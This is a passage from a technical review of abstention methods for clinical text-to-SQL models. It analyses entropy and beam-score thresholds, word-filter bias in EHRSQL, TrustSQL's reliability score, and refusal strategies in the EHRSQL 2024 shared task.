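| Maximum entropy | 100.0 | 3.7 | 100.0 | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| Beam score | 99.2 | 15.8 | 100.0 | 12.5 | 22.3 |
| Word filter alone | 100.0 | 4.1 | 92.3 | 3.0 | 5.8 |
| Entropy and word filter | 99.0 | 53.6 | 94.5 | 50.7 | 66.0 |
| Beam score and word filter | 99.3 | 91.7 | 95.8 | 90.7 | 93.2 |

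When precision must reach 99 percent, the beam score looks more than three times as good as entropy, and a list of words seems to do better than either. Lee and colleagues got an F1 of 89.9 on the same test set from maximum entropy alone, with their own T5-base. Most of the gap between that result and entropy's 6.5 here comes from the precision requirement.

### How one wrong answer can set the threshold

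If a system returns R right answers and W wrong ones, the floor requires

$$\frac{R}{R+W} \ge 0.99 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad R \ge 99\,W$$

To reach 99 percent precision, a system needs at least 99 right answers for every wrong one. It can make no errors if it answers fewer than 100 questions, and only one if it answers between 100 and 199.

The threshold can be found by sorting the validation questions from most to least confident and taking the longest stretch from the top with at least 99 percent precision. Entropy's published recall of 3.7 percent is 28 of the 760 answerable questions, with no errors. The 29th output must have been wrong, because a correct one would have been included. No longer stretch reached 99 percent precision, so at least two of the first 100 outputs were wrong, at least three of the first 200, and so on. The beam score accepted 121 answers, one of them wrong,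 and the 122nd output was also wrong.

The beam score's F1 is slightly higher for recognising answerable questions (27.4) than for answering them correctly (27.2). This can only happen if the wrong answer was to an answerable question, so neither signal let through any unanswerable validation questions at these thresholds.

A made-up example shows how sensitive the rule is to a single error. Suppose the wrong outputs are at ranks 29, 95, 190, 290, 390, 490, 590 and 690, and nearly everything after that is wrong too. The system can answer only 28 questions before precision falls below 99 percent. Removing the question at rank 29 moves every later error up one place. The system can then answer 688 questions with six errors, a precision of 99.1 percent. F1 rises from very poor to excellent, although the order of the other questions has not changed.

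Getting 28 answers out of 28 right does not establish a precision of 99 percent. A system that is wrong 10 percent of the time would get 28 in a row right about once in 20 tries. Ruling out an error rate above 1 percent with 95 percent confidence takes 299 right answers in a row. On the hidden test set, which has roughly 1,200 answerable questions, entropy gave about 40 right answers and the beam score about 150, both without an error. The beam score's result is encouraging but still short of 299. The versions with the word filter, however, fell below 99 percent precision on the test set. For the beam score with the filter, the share of wrong answers rose from 0.7 percent in validation to 4.2 percent.

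Confident errors cause the same problem outside SQL. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) chose thresholds in much the same way for question answering with four small language models. On biomedical questions, one of the models could not reach an error rate of 15 percent using entropy-based scores without refusing nearly every question. One of these scores was the mean log-probability of the answer, which ranks outputs as the beam score does. Phillips and colleagues point out that a signal can separate right from wrong answers well on average and still fail at a strict target, because the average hides the few errors made with high confidence.

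When precision must reach 99 percent, mistakes in the benchmark also start to matter. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studied a general text-to-SQL benchmark that, like EHRSQL, counts a query as correct if it returns the expected result on one database. The study set thresholds meant to keep wrong answers to at most 10 percent of questions, but when two SQL experts judged the answers of two models, the figures were 20.0 and 17.2 percent. Nobody has audited the experiments of Yang and colleagues in this way, but Lee and colleagues corrected some of the reference queries in 2026, two years later. A faulty reference query can lower the number of questions answered by counting a right answer as wrong. It can also hide an error, because a model trained on the same question templates may have learned the faulty query and get credit for repeating it.

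### Recurring words in the unanswerable questions

To build the filter, Yang and colleagues counted every word, word pair and word triple in the answerable and unanswerable questions and sorted them by the ratio of the two counts. These single words came out on top:

| Word | In answerable questions | In unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| department | 1 | 39 |
| you | 1 | 33 |
| appointment | 0 | 25 |
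| can | 0 | 23 |
| phone | 0 | 21 |
| effects | 0 | 20 |

The filter refuses a question if it contains a single word at least 8 times as frequent in unanswerable questions as in answerable ones. The cut-off is 10 times for word pairs and 4 times for triples. Yang and colleagues chose these values by trial to get the highest F1 that still met the required precision on the validation set.

Some of these words belong on the list. MIMIC-III has no phone numbers or appointments, so questions about them are unanswerable, and a hospital could sensibly use a list of such words. But "can" and "you" are a matter of politeness, and a filter that has learned them would refuse "Can you tell me the date of birth of patient 92721?", which the database can answer. Yang and colleagues say the bias arises because people draw on their own past experience when they make up unanswerable questions, so the questions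 vary less and repeat the same keywords.

Since they had no access to the hidden test questions, Yang and colleagues tried to remove the filter's advantage by dividing the old validation set in two:

1. Find the unanswerable questions that contain a word with a ratio above 20 or a word pair with a ratio above 16.
2. Put these questions in the new test set, but keep five for each such word or pair in the new validation set.
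3. Put the remaining unanswerable questions in the new validation set.
4. Divide the answerable questions between the two sets at random.

The new validation set has 558 questions and the new test set has 564. A filter built on the validation set now has few examples of the phrases that are common in the test set, and it no longer helps much. F1 falls from 59.5 to 59.2 for entropy and rises from 60.0 to 62.1 for the beam score. The smaller sets don't explain this, because on a random split into halves the filter still raises F1 from 35.2 to 63.7 for entropy and from 44.3 to 62.9 for the beam score. When Yang and colleagues lowered the ratio cut-offs and kept nine questions per phrase in the validation set, the filter raised F1 for the beam score from 16.0 to 86.5.

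The new split stops the filter from learning the phrases, but they are still there, and anyone who read the new test questions could rebuild the list in minutes. Yang and colleagues concede that some patterns remain and that their remedy is specific to EHRSQL. They suggest that writing answerable questions with the same words would be a fuller remedy, though this would take much more work than moving existing questions around.

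### How stable is the beam score's lead?

These experiments also compare entropy and beam score several times, always requiring at least 99 percent precision. The results in this table don't use the word filter. Each test half has about 380 answerable questions, except for the hidden test set. The last column converts recall into the number of correct answers.

| Test data and model | Entropy F1 | Beam score F1 | Right answers, entropy and beam score |
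|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden test set, T5-base | 6.5 | 22.3 | about 40 and 150 |
| Random split, T5-base | 35.2 | 44.3 | 82 and 109 |
| New split, T5-base | 59.5 | 60.0 | 162 and 164 |
| Ratio cut-offs 22 and 18, five kept | 45.5 | 51.5 | 113 and 133 |
| Ratio cut-offs 18 and 15, nine kept | 14.6 | 16.0 | 30 and 33 |
| Ratio cut-offs 16 and 10, twelve kept | 16.9 | 6.6 | 35 and 13 |
| New split, T5-small | 22.0 | 27.2 | 47 and 60 |
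| New split, T5-large | 7.6 | 15.0 | 15 and 31 |

The beam score leads in seven of the eight rows, but its lead varies widely and is two questions on the new split. Entropy leads only in the row with cut-offs of 16 and 10, and that comparison is not fair. No entropy threshold reached 99 percent precision on that validation set, so Yang and colleagues used the most precise one available, which gave 27 right answers out of 28. Had they applied the rule strictly, entropy would have refused every question and the beam score would have won. On the test half, however, the exempted entropy threshold gave 35 right answers and no errors, against 13 for the beam score, so the strict rule would have excluded the better threshold.

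Entropy's F1 varies across splits by much more than the gap between entropy and beam score. With T5-base it ranges from 14.6 to 59.5 on different splits of the same 1,122 questions. Raising the ratio cut-offs slightly, from 20 and 16 to 22 and 18, lowers it by 14 points. Part of this drop may come from the model, which Yang and colleagues retrained for the new split, because a retrained model can make different confident errors. The rows also share most of their questions, so seven wins out of eight is weaker evidence than seven wins in separate experiments.

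T5-large, the biggest of the three models, has by far the lowest scores, but this hardly shows that it writes worse SQL. With entropy, it answered 16 test questions and got one wrong. Yang and colleagues write that precision on the test set drops significantly for T5-small and suggest that a small model generalises less well. In their own figures, however, precision drops for T5-large, to 93.8 and 93.9 percent, and stays at about 98 percent for T5-small. With 16 answers, one error lowers precision by about six points, so the drop need not be explained by model size.

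Of the two signals, the beam score is probably the better choice when precision must be very high. But the 16-point gap on the hidden test set can't be used to predict how much the beam score would gain elsewhere. The gap also doesn't show that log-probability is inherently better than entropy, because Yang and colleagues compared the average log-probability over all tokens with the maximum token entropy. They didn't test mean entropy or the lowest token log-probability, either of which would have helped separate the effect of the measure from the effect of averaging or taking an extreme value.

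A sounder comparison would include a margin of error. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (Richardson, 2026) estimated one for the difference between two signals on 800 questions from BIRD, another text-to-SQL benchmark, by repeatedly resampling the questions with replacement. Mean log-probability had an AUROC of 0.669, and self-consistency, which measures how often a model writes the same query when asked repeatedly, had 0.675. The 95 percent interval for the difference ran from −0.028 to 0.017, so the data do not show which is better. Even a careful overall ranking does not show how well a signal works under a strict error limit. With a target of at most 20 percent errors, using self-consistency let the model answer only 1 percent of the questions, although it was the best of the signals that needed no second model or access to token probabilities.

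### Weak signals or an easy benchmark?

Yang and colleagues conclude that the benchmark is too easy, since the word filter nearly solves it without any understanding of the question. The result could also mean that entropy and the beam score are poor signals, since they miss questions that a list of words catches. The counts give some support to both readings, but much less than the jump from 22.3 to 93.2 suggests.

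With the filter, the beam score answered 702 validation questions, five of them wrongly. Working back from the published scores shows that all five questions were answerable. Without the filter, precision at the same beam-score threshold must have been below 99 percent. That would have taken at least three more errors, because 7 errors in 704 answers is still just under 1 percent. So the filter had to remove at least three confidently answered unanswerable questions out of 362, and perhaps not many more, to raise validation F1 from 27.2 to 95.4.

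Comparing the methods at similar recall better shows how much the word list helps. Test recall was 91.1 percent with the percentile threshold of Lee and colleagues and 90.7 percent with the beam score and filter. Per 1,000 test questions, the percentile threshold returned about 77 wrong answers, and the filtered beam score returned about 27. This is a real gain, equal to 3.3 F1 points, though some of it may be due to the beam score or a different training run. The other 67 or so points by which the filter appears to help the beam score come from measuring the unfiltered score at a threshold that a few errors had pushed to the top of the ranking.

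The filter's own F1 of 5.8 is just as misleading in the other direction. The model of Lee and colleagues wrote wrong queries for about 28 of the 760 answerable validation questions, so a perfect detector of unanswerable questions would reach a precision of only 96.3 percent if it let all the answerable ones through. No word list can reach 99 percent without also refusing most answerable questions, because the words in a question are a poor guide to whether the query will be right. Catching wrong queries therefore requires entropy or the beam score. The beam score did this rather well, leaving five wrong queries among 702 answers when combined with the filter.

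On the new split, questions with telltale phrases, such as mentions of phone numbers or appointments, seldom caused confident errors in the retrained model, which is evidence against the idea that they are the ones that fool it. The new test set has about 184 unanswerable questions, many of them chosen for those phrases. At thresholds that let the system answer over 160 questions, entropy and the beam score each let through two of the unanswerable ones.

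The benchmark is easy mainly because its question templates recur. A word list would help little with a new kind of unanswerable question. Researchers have since tried to make the task harder with new datasets. *SCARE* (2025) takes unanswerable questions from EHRSQL and adds harder ones about columns that a hospital database could plausibly have but the one being queried lacks.

Song, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents*, went further and divided the MIMIC-III questions so that each template appears in only one of the training, calibration and test sets. They tested agents, which are language models that can run a query, look at the result and try again. The best agent, built on GPT-4o, answered a third of the unanswerable questions, and 46 percent of all its answers were wrong. They then added a monitor that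 estimates the probability that an answer is right. When they required a probability of at least 80 percent, the system returned few answers or none. Unlike T5, GPT-4o had no training on these questions, so the new templates only partly explain the poor results.

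## Choosing the threshold from the cost of a wrong answer

A 99 percent precision floor limits how often a system may be wrong, but the method gives no reason to choose 99 percent over 95. A designer can instead derive the threshold from the harm a wrong answer does. If one wrong answer does as much harm as ten right answers do good, and declining to answer does neither, the system should answer only when its probability of being right is above 10/11, or about 91 percent. This rule applies to each answer separately. A precision floor applies to the average, so a system can meet a 99 percent floor while giving one answer that is sure to be wrong, provided 99 others are certain to be right.

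*TrustSQL* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark built around the cost of a wrong answer. The benchmark combines four text-to-SQL datasets: ATIS (flights), Advising (university courses), EHRSQL (hospital records) and Spider (many small databases on unrelated subjects). The test sets contain 476, 533, 934 and 527 answerable questions, respectively, and each has an equal number of unanswerable ones.

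### Five kinds of unanswerable question

Lee, Chay and colleagues wrote the unanswerable questions themselves, with help from GPT-4. For three of the five types they imagined a column that the database lacks and asked about it as if it existed. These examples belong to a Spider database about orchestras:

| Type | What the database cannot supply | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | A column that resembles an existing one | "What is the average attendance capacity for all the shows?" |
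| Related | A column that would fit naturally into the database | "Which orchestra has the most members?" |
| Unrelated | A column that belongs in some other database | "What aircraft does Charles Dutoit own?" |
| Non-SQL | A task that SQL cannot perform | "Identify the top three significant features that influence attendance." |
| External knowledge | Expertise or causal understanding | "What advantages does diversity bring to an orchestra?" |

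The first example can easily mislead a system because the database records attendance but not capacity. One system averaged the attendance column and returned 1326.4, even though GPT-4o had checked both the question and the finished query.

Surface questions were the hardest type for a fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter detector, which caught 38 to 61 percent of them, depending on the dataset. GPT-4o caught 78 to 96 percent. Both detectors caught at least 96 percent of the questions that need external knowledge. Lee, Chay and colleagues write that unrelated columns are harder to detect than related ones, but their figures show the reverse in seven of eight comparisons. They report results by question type only for detectors, so it remains unclear which types an entropy threshold misses.

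Three of the same researchers later studied missing-column questions again in *SCARE*. When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the question and a candidate query in one step, it recognised 60 percent of the missing-column questions taken from EHRSQL and 54 percent of the newly written ones. It recognised only 32 percent of ambiguous questions such as "Sodium?", a category that TrustSQL leaves out.

TrustSQL includes unanswerable questions only in its test sets, to imitate their unexpected arrival in real use. A designer therefore has to set the threshold without having seen any. Setting the threshold was easier for EHRSQL, because the percentile rule used both a validation set containing such questions and their exact share.

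### The reliability score and the ideal rule

The reliability score gives each question x one of three values:

$$\phi_c(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{for a right answer, or for refusing an unanswerable question} \\ 0 & \text{for refusing an answerable question} \\ -c & \text{for a wrong answer, including any answer to an unanswerable question} \end{cases}$$

RS(c) is the average score over all test questions, multiplied by 100. Lee, Chay and colleagues use penalties of 0, 10, and N, the number of test questions. With a penalty of N, a single mistake makes RS negative even if everything else is right.

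The earlier hypothetical system received 100 questions, 33 of them unanswerable. It gave 60 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and it correctly refused 27 questions. Its RS(0) is 87 and its RS(10) is 60 + 27 − 100 = −13. A system that refuses everything scores 33 at any penalty. The first system has a precision of 86 percent and an F1 of 88 percent, but it scores lower than the system that refuses everything once the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 5.4 times the credit for a right one.

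To find the best decision for one question, let p be the probability that the generated answer is correct and q the probability that the question is unanswerable. Answering earns 1 with probability p and costs c otherwise, so its expected score is p − c(1 − p). Refusing earns 1 only if the question is unanswerable, so its expected score is q. Answering is better when

$$p - c(1-p) > q \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{c+q}{1+c}$$

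For c = 10, the required probability is 0.909 if the question is certainly answerable and 0.914 if q is 5 percent. For c = 1, it is about 0.5. Even with no penalty (c = 0), the system should refuse whenever q exceeds p, because a correct refusal earns a point.

The rule is stricter than it looks, because q also limits p. An unanswerable question has no correct answer, so p cannot exceed 1 − q. Putting this into the rule shows that answering can only pay if

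$$q < \frac{1}{c+2}$$

With c = 10, the limit is one in twelve, or 8.3 percent, so even a model that writes flawless SQL should refuse a question with a 10 percent chance of being unanswerable. In TrustSQL that chance starts at 50 percent, so the system needs strong evidence that a question is answerable before it answers.

*Reliable Visual Question Answering* (Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues, 2022) uses nearly the same rule for questions about images. It gives every refusal a score of 0, whether or not an answer existed, which removes q from the formula and leaves a threshold of c/(1 + c). Song and colleagues use the reliability score with this simpler threshold. Only 3 percent of their questions are unanswerable, and using the exact threshold changed no score by more than 0.01 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

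*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) instead derives the penalty for a wrong answer from the threshold. For a confidence target t, the penalty is t/(1 − t), or 9 when t is 0.9, and the paper proposes stating both in a test's instructions. Ideally the penalty would match the likely harm, but the paper describes this as impractical because harm depends on the application and its users. A hospital choosing a threshold for its own database only has to consider its own application and users, but it still has to express the harm as a number.

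A model can follow an accuracy target in its prompt only if it has learned to. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trained a single language model to answer or abstain according to such a target. A T5 model that only writes SQL cannot do this, so the designer has to choose a threshold on its scores based on how harmful a wrong answer would be.

### Why raw scores do not fit the rule

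For output A from the earlier comparison, the model's probability for the whole output is 0.33, while the beam score corresponds to an average token probability of 0.95. The maximum entropy, 1.08 nats, isn't a probability. With c = 10, the system will answer if its designer uses 0.95 for p and refuse if its designer uses 0.33.

The designer first has to calibrate the signal, for instance by measuring how often outputs with similar scores were right on held-out questions, because none of these numbers is p, the probability that the answer is correct. Several different queries may return the right answer, in which case p is higher than the model's probability for any one of them. If the question is unanswerable, p is zero, however much probability the model assigns to its query.

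Skipping this step can lead to serious errors. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2022), in *Calibrated Interpretation*, found that all the models they fine-tuned for text-to-SQL were substantially overconfident. The small size of SQL datasets explained little of this. When they trained T5-small on 7,794 dialogue commands, as many examples as Spider has, its average gap between confidence and accuracy was 2.4 points, compared with 7.6 points on Spider.

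The monitor that Song and colleagues trained to judge an agent's answers had the same fault. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the monitor gave 44 percent of the answers a raw score of at least 0.9, but only 71 percent of these were right. At c = 10, these answers would lose an average of 2.19 points each, since 0.71 − 10 × 0.29 = −2.19. After calibration, the monitor's probabilities matched the observed accuracy much better, and few answers still scored above 0.9.

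Any mistakes in the labels also carry over into the calibration. Liu and colleagues estimate that 17.5 percent of the questions in a variant of Spider have a defective reference query, about twice the 9 percent chance of error that a penalty of 10 allows.

TrustSQL's validation questions are all answerable, so calibrating on them estimates how often a query is right when the question is answerable. It does not estimate q, and at c = 10 a small error in q can reverse the decision.

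### Cutting where the cumulative score stops rising

Lee, Chay and colleagues avoid probabilities and search for a threshold directly on the validation outputs:

1. Give each correct query +1 and each incorrect query −1.
2. Sort the outputs from most to least confident.
3. Add up the scores in that order, and set the threshold where the running total stops increasing.
4. Apply this threshold to the test set.

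This method is simple and needs no calibration, because it only uses the order of the outputs. But it scores each right output +1 and each wrong one −1, whatever the value of c. The total keeps rising as long as more than half of the next outputs are right, so the method sets the threshold where p falls to about 0.5. That is ideal for c = 1, but for c = 10 the threshold should be where p falls to 0.91.

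A made-up validation set of 500 outputs, in groups of 100 by confidence, shows the size of the difference:

| Outputs by confidence | Right | Wrong | Change with −1 per error | Change with −10 per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 99 | 1 | +98 | +89 |
| 101–200 | 95 | 5 | +90 | +45 |
| 201–300 | 80 | 20 | +60 | −120 |
| 301–400 | 60 | 40 | +20 | −340 |
| 401–500 | 40 | 60 | −20 | −560 |

With a penalty of 1, the total peaks after 400 outputs. With a penalty of 10, it peaks at +134 after 200 outputs. A system that used the 400-output threshold with a penalty of 10 would score −326.

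The remedy is to use the actual penalty for a wrong answer in step 1. Whitehead and colleagues did this for questions about images. For each penalty, they chose the threshold that gave the best score on validation data. In TrustSQL, a threshold chosen this way would still let the system answer too many questions, because the validation set contains no unanswerable ones. Answering an unanswerable question incurs the penalty of c points and forfeits the one point for a correct refusal, so it scores c + 1 points lower than refusing.

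### What the two signals scored

Lee, Chay and colleagues tested two signals on T5-3B, a larger version of the model in the EHRSQL experiments. One is maximum entropy. The other takes the highest token probability at each position and then the lowest of these values over the whole output:

$$m = \min_i \max_v p_i(v)$$

The measure comes from Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme, who use the same weakest-link argument that Somov and Tutubalina make for maximum entropy. On a dataset of dialogue commands, T5-large had a calibration error of 8.3 points with the minimum and 18.0 with the mean.

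The two signals usually agree, but not always. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.60 and another 0.40, the entropy is 0.67 nats. If it gives one token 0.70 and thirty others 0.01 each, the top probability is higher, which suggests more confidence, but the entropy is also higher, at 1.63 nats, which suggests less.

One sentence in the paper's results swaps the names of the entropy-based and probability-based methods. The results here use the definitions in the paper's method descriptions, which are correct. The counts come from the paper's supplement and reproduce its RS(10) scores.

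| Dataset and signal | Right answers | Wrong answers to answerable questions | Answers to unanswerable questions | RS(0) | RS(10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS, maximum entropy | 151 | 35 | 20 | 63.8 | 6.0 |
| ATIS, lowest top probability | 132 | 22 | 22 | 61.6 | 15.3 |
| Advising, maximum entropy | 281 | 30 | 19 | 74.6 | 28.6 |
| Advising, lowest top probability | 286 | 34 | 26 | 74.4 | 18.1 |
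| EHRSQL, maximum entropy | 725 | 27 | 65 | 85.3 | 36.1 |
| EHRSQL, lowest top probability | 725 | 26 | 65 | 85.3 | 36.6 |
| Spider, maximum entropy | 169 | 55 | 82 | 58.3 | −71.7 |
| Spider, lowest top probability | 117 | 33 | 46 | 56.7 | −18.2 |

Refusing every question scores 50 on each dataset, and at c = 10 both signals score lower than that on every dataset. The system still refused between 84 and 96 percent of the unanswerable questions, depending on the dataset, even though its designers had set the threshold without using any unanswerable questions. On RS(0), which doesn't penalise mistakes, all eight results score higher than refusing everything.

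The lowest top probability has the better RS(10) on three datasets, but this is weak evidence that it ranks outputs better. On every dataset, the signal that accepted fewer answers got the higher score, and on EHRSQL the whole difference comes from one wrong query. The heuristic accepts too many answers for c = 10, so the signal that happens to get the stricter threshold has an advantage. A fair comparison would set the thresholds so that both signals accept the same number of answers, or choose both thresholds for the actual penalty.

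The same counts show how high a penalty each system can bear. It beats total refusal as long as

$$c < \frac{R - U}{W + U}$$

where R is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong answers to answerable questions, and U the number of answers to unanswerable ones. For maximum entropy the limit is 7.2 on EHRSQL, 5.3 on Advising, 2.4 on ATIS and 0.6 on Spider. A user who considers one wrong answer as bad as five right ones are good should use the system on the first two databases and leave it switched off on the others.

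### Detectors, voting and a single answered question

A designer can also add separate models that decide when to refuse. Lee, Chay and colleagues tested a detector that looks at the question before the model writes a query, another that checks the finished query, and both together. For T5 these were fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter models. For GPT-3.5, GPT-4o did the checking. They also had GPT-3.5 write each query five times and answer only if all five samples agreed. Each cell gives RS(0) and then RS(10), and the score to beat is always the 50 points for refusing everything:

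| System | ATIS | Advising | EHRSQL | Spider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, lowest top probability | 61.6 / 15.3 | 74.4 / 18.1 | 85.3 / 36.6 | 56.7 / −18.2 |
| T5, both detectors | 64.3 / 13.9 | 58.9 / −21.8 | 66.5 / 14.6 | 64.3 / −66.6 |
| T5, distance from training data | 67.5 / −9.1 | 57.1 / −315.3 | 67.6 / 14.1 | 50.1 / 50.1 |
| GPT-3.5, question detector | 88.9 / −2.5 | 88.7 / −3.2 | 85.3 / −48.0 | 67.1 / −126.5 |
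| GPT-3.5, both detectors | 54.5 / 51.4 | 58.9 / 45.8 | 57.4 / 46.7 | 67.6 / −41.5 |
| GPT-3.5, five votes | 66.2 / 41.0 | 67.4 / 40.2 | 73.4 / 45.0 | 50.7 / 29.8 |

The fairest comparison is among the T5 systems, which all use the same query writer. At c = 10, the lowest top probability beats the pair of detectors on all four datasets and needs no additional model. The detectors were trained on unanswerable questions from another dataset, so they too were tested on unfamiliar data.

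GPT-3.5 with only a question detector has the best RS(0) on ATIS and Advising, but its RS(10) is below zero on both. It answers almost every answerable question, and at this penalty even a moderate share of wrong queries makes the score negative. Adding the query check makes the system very cautious. On ATIS it gave 43 right answers and 3 wrong ones and refused every unanswerable question, for an RS(10) of 51.4.

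Voting does well on the first three datasets but needs five generations per question. Unlike the T5 systems, it uses GPT-3.5 to write queries, so we can't tell from the table how much of its performance comes from voting and how much from GPT-3.5. On Spider, voting scores 29.8 and the lowest top probability method scores −18.2, even though voting's answers are right less often (53 percent compared with 60). Voting scores higher because it answered 47 questions instead of 196.

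The distance method abstains when the Mahalanobis distance between the model's internal representation of the question and those of the training questions is too large. On Spider, it answered one question correctly and refused the other 1,053. Its score of 50.1 is the best in the table for that dataset, and it stays the same at any penalty because the method gave no wrong answers. On Advising, the same method and threshold rule answered half of the unanswerable questions and scored −315.3, so the Spider result reflects an extreme threshold rather than a good signal.

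### Does a score that total refusal can win measure usefulness?

Lee, Chay and colleagues defend giving 50 points to a system that refuses every question. They say such a system fails at text-to-SQL but carries no risk, while one that always answers may do more harm than good. They call a system deployable if its score is above zero.

The first part of this defence is sound. If a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right one does good, staff are better off without most of these systems. This holds even without the extra points for refusing unanswerable questions. Under the scoring of Whitehead and colleagues, where every refusal earns 0, the EHRSQL system with maximum entropy would get 725 − 920 = −195 points over 1,868 questions, which is still worse than the 0 points for refusing every question.

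A deployed system should score higher than one that refuses every question, which earns a score equal to the share of unanswerable questions. On TrustSQL that is 50 points, so the EHRSQL system does worse than total refusal even though its RS(10) of 36.1 is well above zero. Song and colleagues make the same comparison on data where 3 percent of questions are unanswerable, so total refusal scores 0.03, or 3 points on TrustSQL's scale. At a penalty of 1, their monitor raised GPT-4o's score from 0.08 to 0.24. At a penalty of 9, the calibrated probability exceeded 0.9 for only three of 2,101 questions, and the score fell to 0.03, the same as total refusal.

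The share of unanswerable questions can also change which system wins. Suppose the EHRSQL system keeps its error rates within each group, and only the mix of questions changes:

| Unanswerable questions | RS(10), maximum entropy | RS(10), refusing everything |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47.5 | 5 |
| 33% | 40.4 | 33 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 50 |

The two are equal at about 39 percent. Half of the questions in TrustSQL are unanswerable by design, so the result for this system may not hold for a hospital whose staff mostly ask questions that the database can answer. On the other three datasets, the systems would score below total refusal even if every question were answerable, because they produce too many wrong queries at the thresholds they used. On answerable questions alone, maximum entropy has an RS(10) of −41.8 on ATIS, −3.6 on Advising and −72.3 on Spider, where total refusal would score 0.

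Giving credit for each correct refusal is also somewhat odd. A refusal is useful because the nurse can infer from it that the database probably lacks the information. If the system refuses every question, the nurse learns nothing from its refusals, but the score still counts half of them as successes.

*SCARE* criticises this kind of all-or-nothing scoring for mixing the ability to write SQL with the ability to check it, and it reports several measures separately. A method that first classified the question and then checked the query recognised 93 percent of the unanswerable questions, but it returned a query for only 81 percent of the answerable questions that came with a correct query. A method that did both in one step recognised 71 percent of the unanswerable questions and returned a query for 99.5 percent of the same answerable ones. Which method is better depends on how much harm a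 wrong answer does and what share of questions are unanswerable, and a hospital can use its own figures for both.

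## Scoring the least certain tokens in the EHRSQL 2024 competition

The TrustSQL systems scored worse than refusing every question would have, partly because their thresholds were set without regard to the penalty for wrong answers. In early 2024, two TrustSQL researchers helped run the EHRSQL competition, in which teams could tune their refusal rules to the penalty. Eight teams finished, and they were ranked by RS(10), the reliability score that subtracts ten points for each wrong answer. The test set has 1,167 questions, of which 233 (20 percent) are unanswerable. The questions are about the records of 100 patients in a demonstration version of MIMIC-IV, a newer hospital database.

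According to the *Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling*, the organisers wanted harder questions because a word filter had nearly solved the original ones. They added unanswerable questions from TrustSQL to the validation and test sets but not to the training set. They also held back 34 of the 134 answerable templates from training. A model may therefore be unsure about a question only because its template is new, which could not happen in the first EHRSQL experiments. Only 450 of the 5,124 training questions (8.8 percent) are unanswerable, according to the second-placed team's paper, *PromptMind Team at EHRSQL-2024* (2024).

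### How ProbGate scores a query

The third-placed team used GPT-3.5, which they could fine-tune and run only through OpenAI's programming interface. Kim, Han and Kim (2024), in *ProbGate at EHRSQL 2024*, trained it on the 4,674 answerable questions and left out the rest. Their filter, ProbGate, decides what to refuse:

1. Generate a query for every test question and record the log-probability of each token.
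2. Drop the tokens that are SQL keywords, such as `SELECT` or `BETWEEN`.
3. Keep the ten lowest log-probabilities among the remaining tokens.
4. Average these ten to get the score of the query.
5. Rank all test queries by score and refuse a chosen number from the bottom.
6. Run the remaining queries on the database and refuse those that cause an error.

Kim and colleagues drop the keywords because they expect the model to invent a table or column more often than a piece of syntax. Averaging the ten least certain tokens is a compromise between averaging all tokens and using only the least certain one. Output A from the earlier comparison, with one token at 0.40 and 19 at 0.99, scores −0.101 if none of its tokens are keywords. Output B, with every token at 0.94, scores −0.062. ProbGate ranks A as less certain, whereas the beam score ranks B as less certain. Adding 80 routine tokens to A, which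 diluted the effect of its uncertain token on the beam score, leaves its ProbGate score unchanged.

The published scores are detailed enough to recover the number of answers of each kind, assuming that step 5 refused exactly the stated number:

| Filter on the test set | RS(10) | Right answers | Wrong answers to answerable questions | Answers to unanswerable questions | Answerable questions refused |
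|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −191.25 | 858 | 76 | 233 | 0 |
| Refuse 450 | 66.58 | 702 | 7 | 8 | 225 |
| Refuse 450, then execution check | 72.06 | 702 | 5 | 4 | 227 |
| Refuse 425, then execution check | 74.21 | 727 | 5 | 4 | 202 |

The final system blocked 300 of the 309 wrong answers, but also 131 of the 858 right ones. Its precision is 98.8 percent and its recall 78 percent. On the first EHRSQL test set, the beam score of Yang and colleagues reached only 12.5 percent recall with a threshold set for 99 percent precision. The comparison favors ProbGate because it had a stronger query generator and a cut-off chosen with the help of test scores.

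The execution check caught only six queries, but each would have lost ten points. It rejected no right answers, since a query that fails to run cannot be right. Lowering refusals from 450 to 425 then let 25 more queries through, and all 25 were right. If such queries were right only 91 percent of the time, roughly the break-even rate at this penalty, all 25 would be right about 9 percent of the time, so the cut-off was probably still too strict.

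### Where the cut-off came from

Kim and colleagues learned about the test set by submitting answers to the scoring site. Refusing every question scored 19.97, so 19.97 percent of the questions were unanswerable. Answering every question gave an RS(0) of 73.52, so 73.52 percent of the queries were right. From these two numbers they worked out that the model answered about 92 percent of the answerable questions correctly. With a perfect ranking, 309 refusals would have removed every error. They chose to refuse about 425 "according to the empirical findings", but the organisers' overview attributes the threshold to the share of unanswerable questions in the validation set.

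A hospital has no scoring site with the correct answers to future questions, so it would have to label a sample of its own questions, and the result would hold only as long as new questions resemble the sample. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they built the system to maximise RS(10) and that its settings are sensitive to new data.

Step 5 is also a problem for a live system, because a query has a rank only within a batch. If a nurse asks one question, the system doesn't have 1,166 others to rank it against. The hospital could record the score at the cut-off and use it as a fixed threshold.

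The sixth-placed team, Thomas, Mishra and colleagues (2024), used a fixed threshold in *LTRC-IIITH at EHRSQL 2024*. They added up the log-probabilities of all tokens and refused any query with a total below −0.4, which corresponds to a probability of about 67 percent for the whole query. This rule can judge one question at a time, although they too chose the threshold by looking at the distribution of scores on the test set. They report RS(10) for several thresholds, and it barely changes between −0.4 (43.70) and −0.2 (43.87). The stricter threshold, −0.2, gave 17 wrong answers instead of 27 but made 98 fewer correct decisions, counting both right answers and correct refusals, and these changes nearly cancel out at a penalty of ten.

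### Why the trained classifiers did worse

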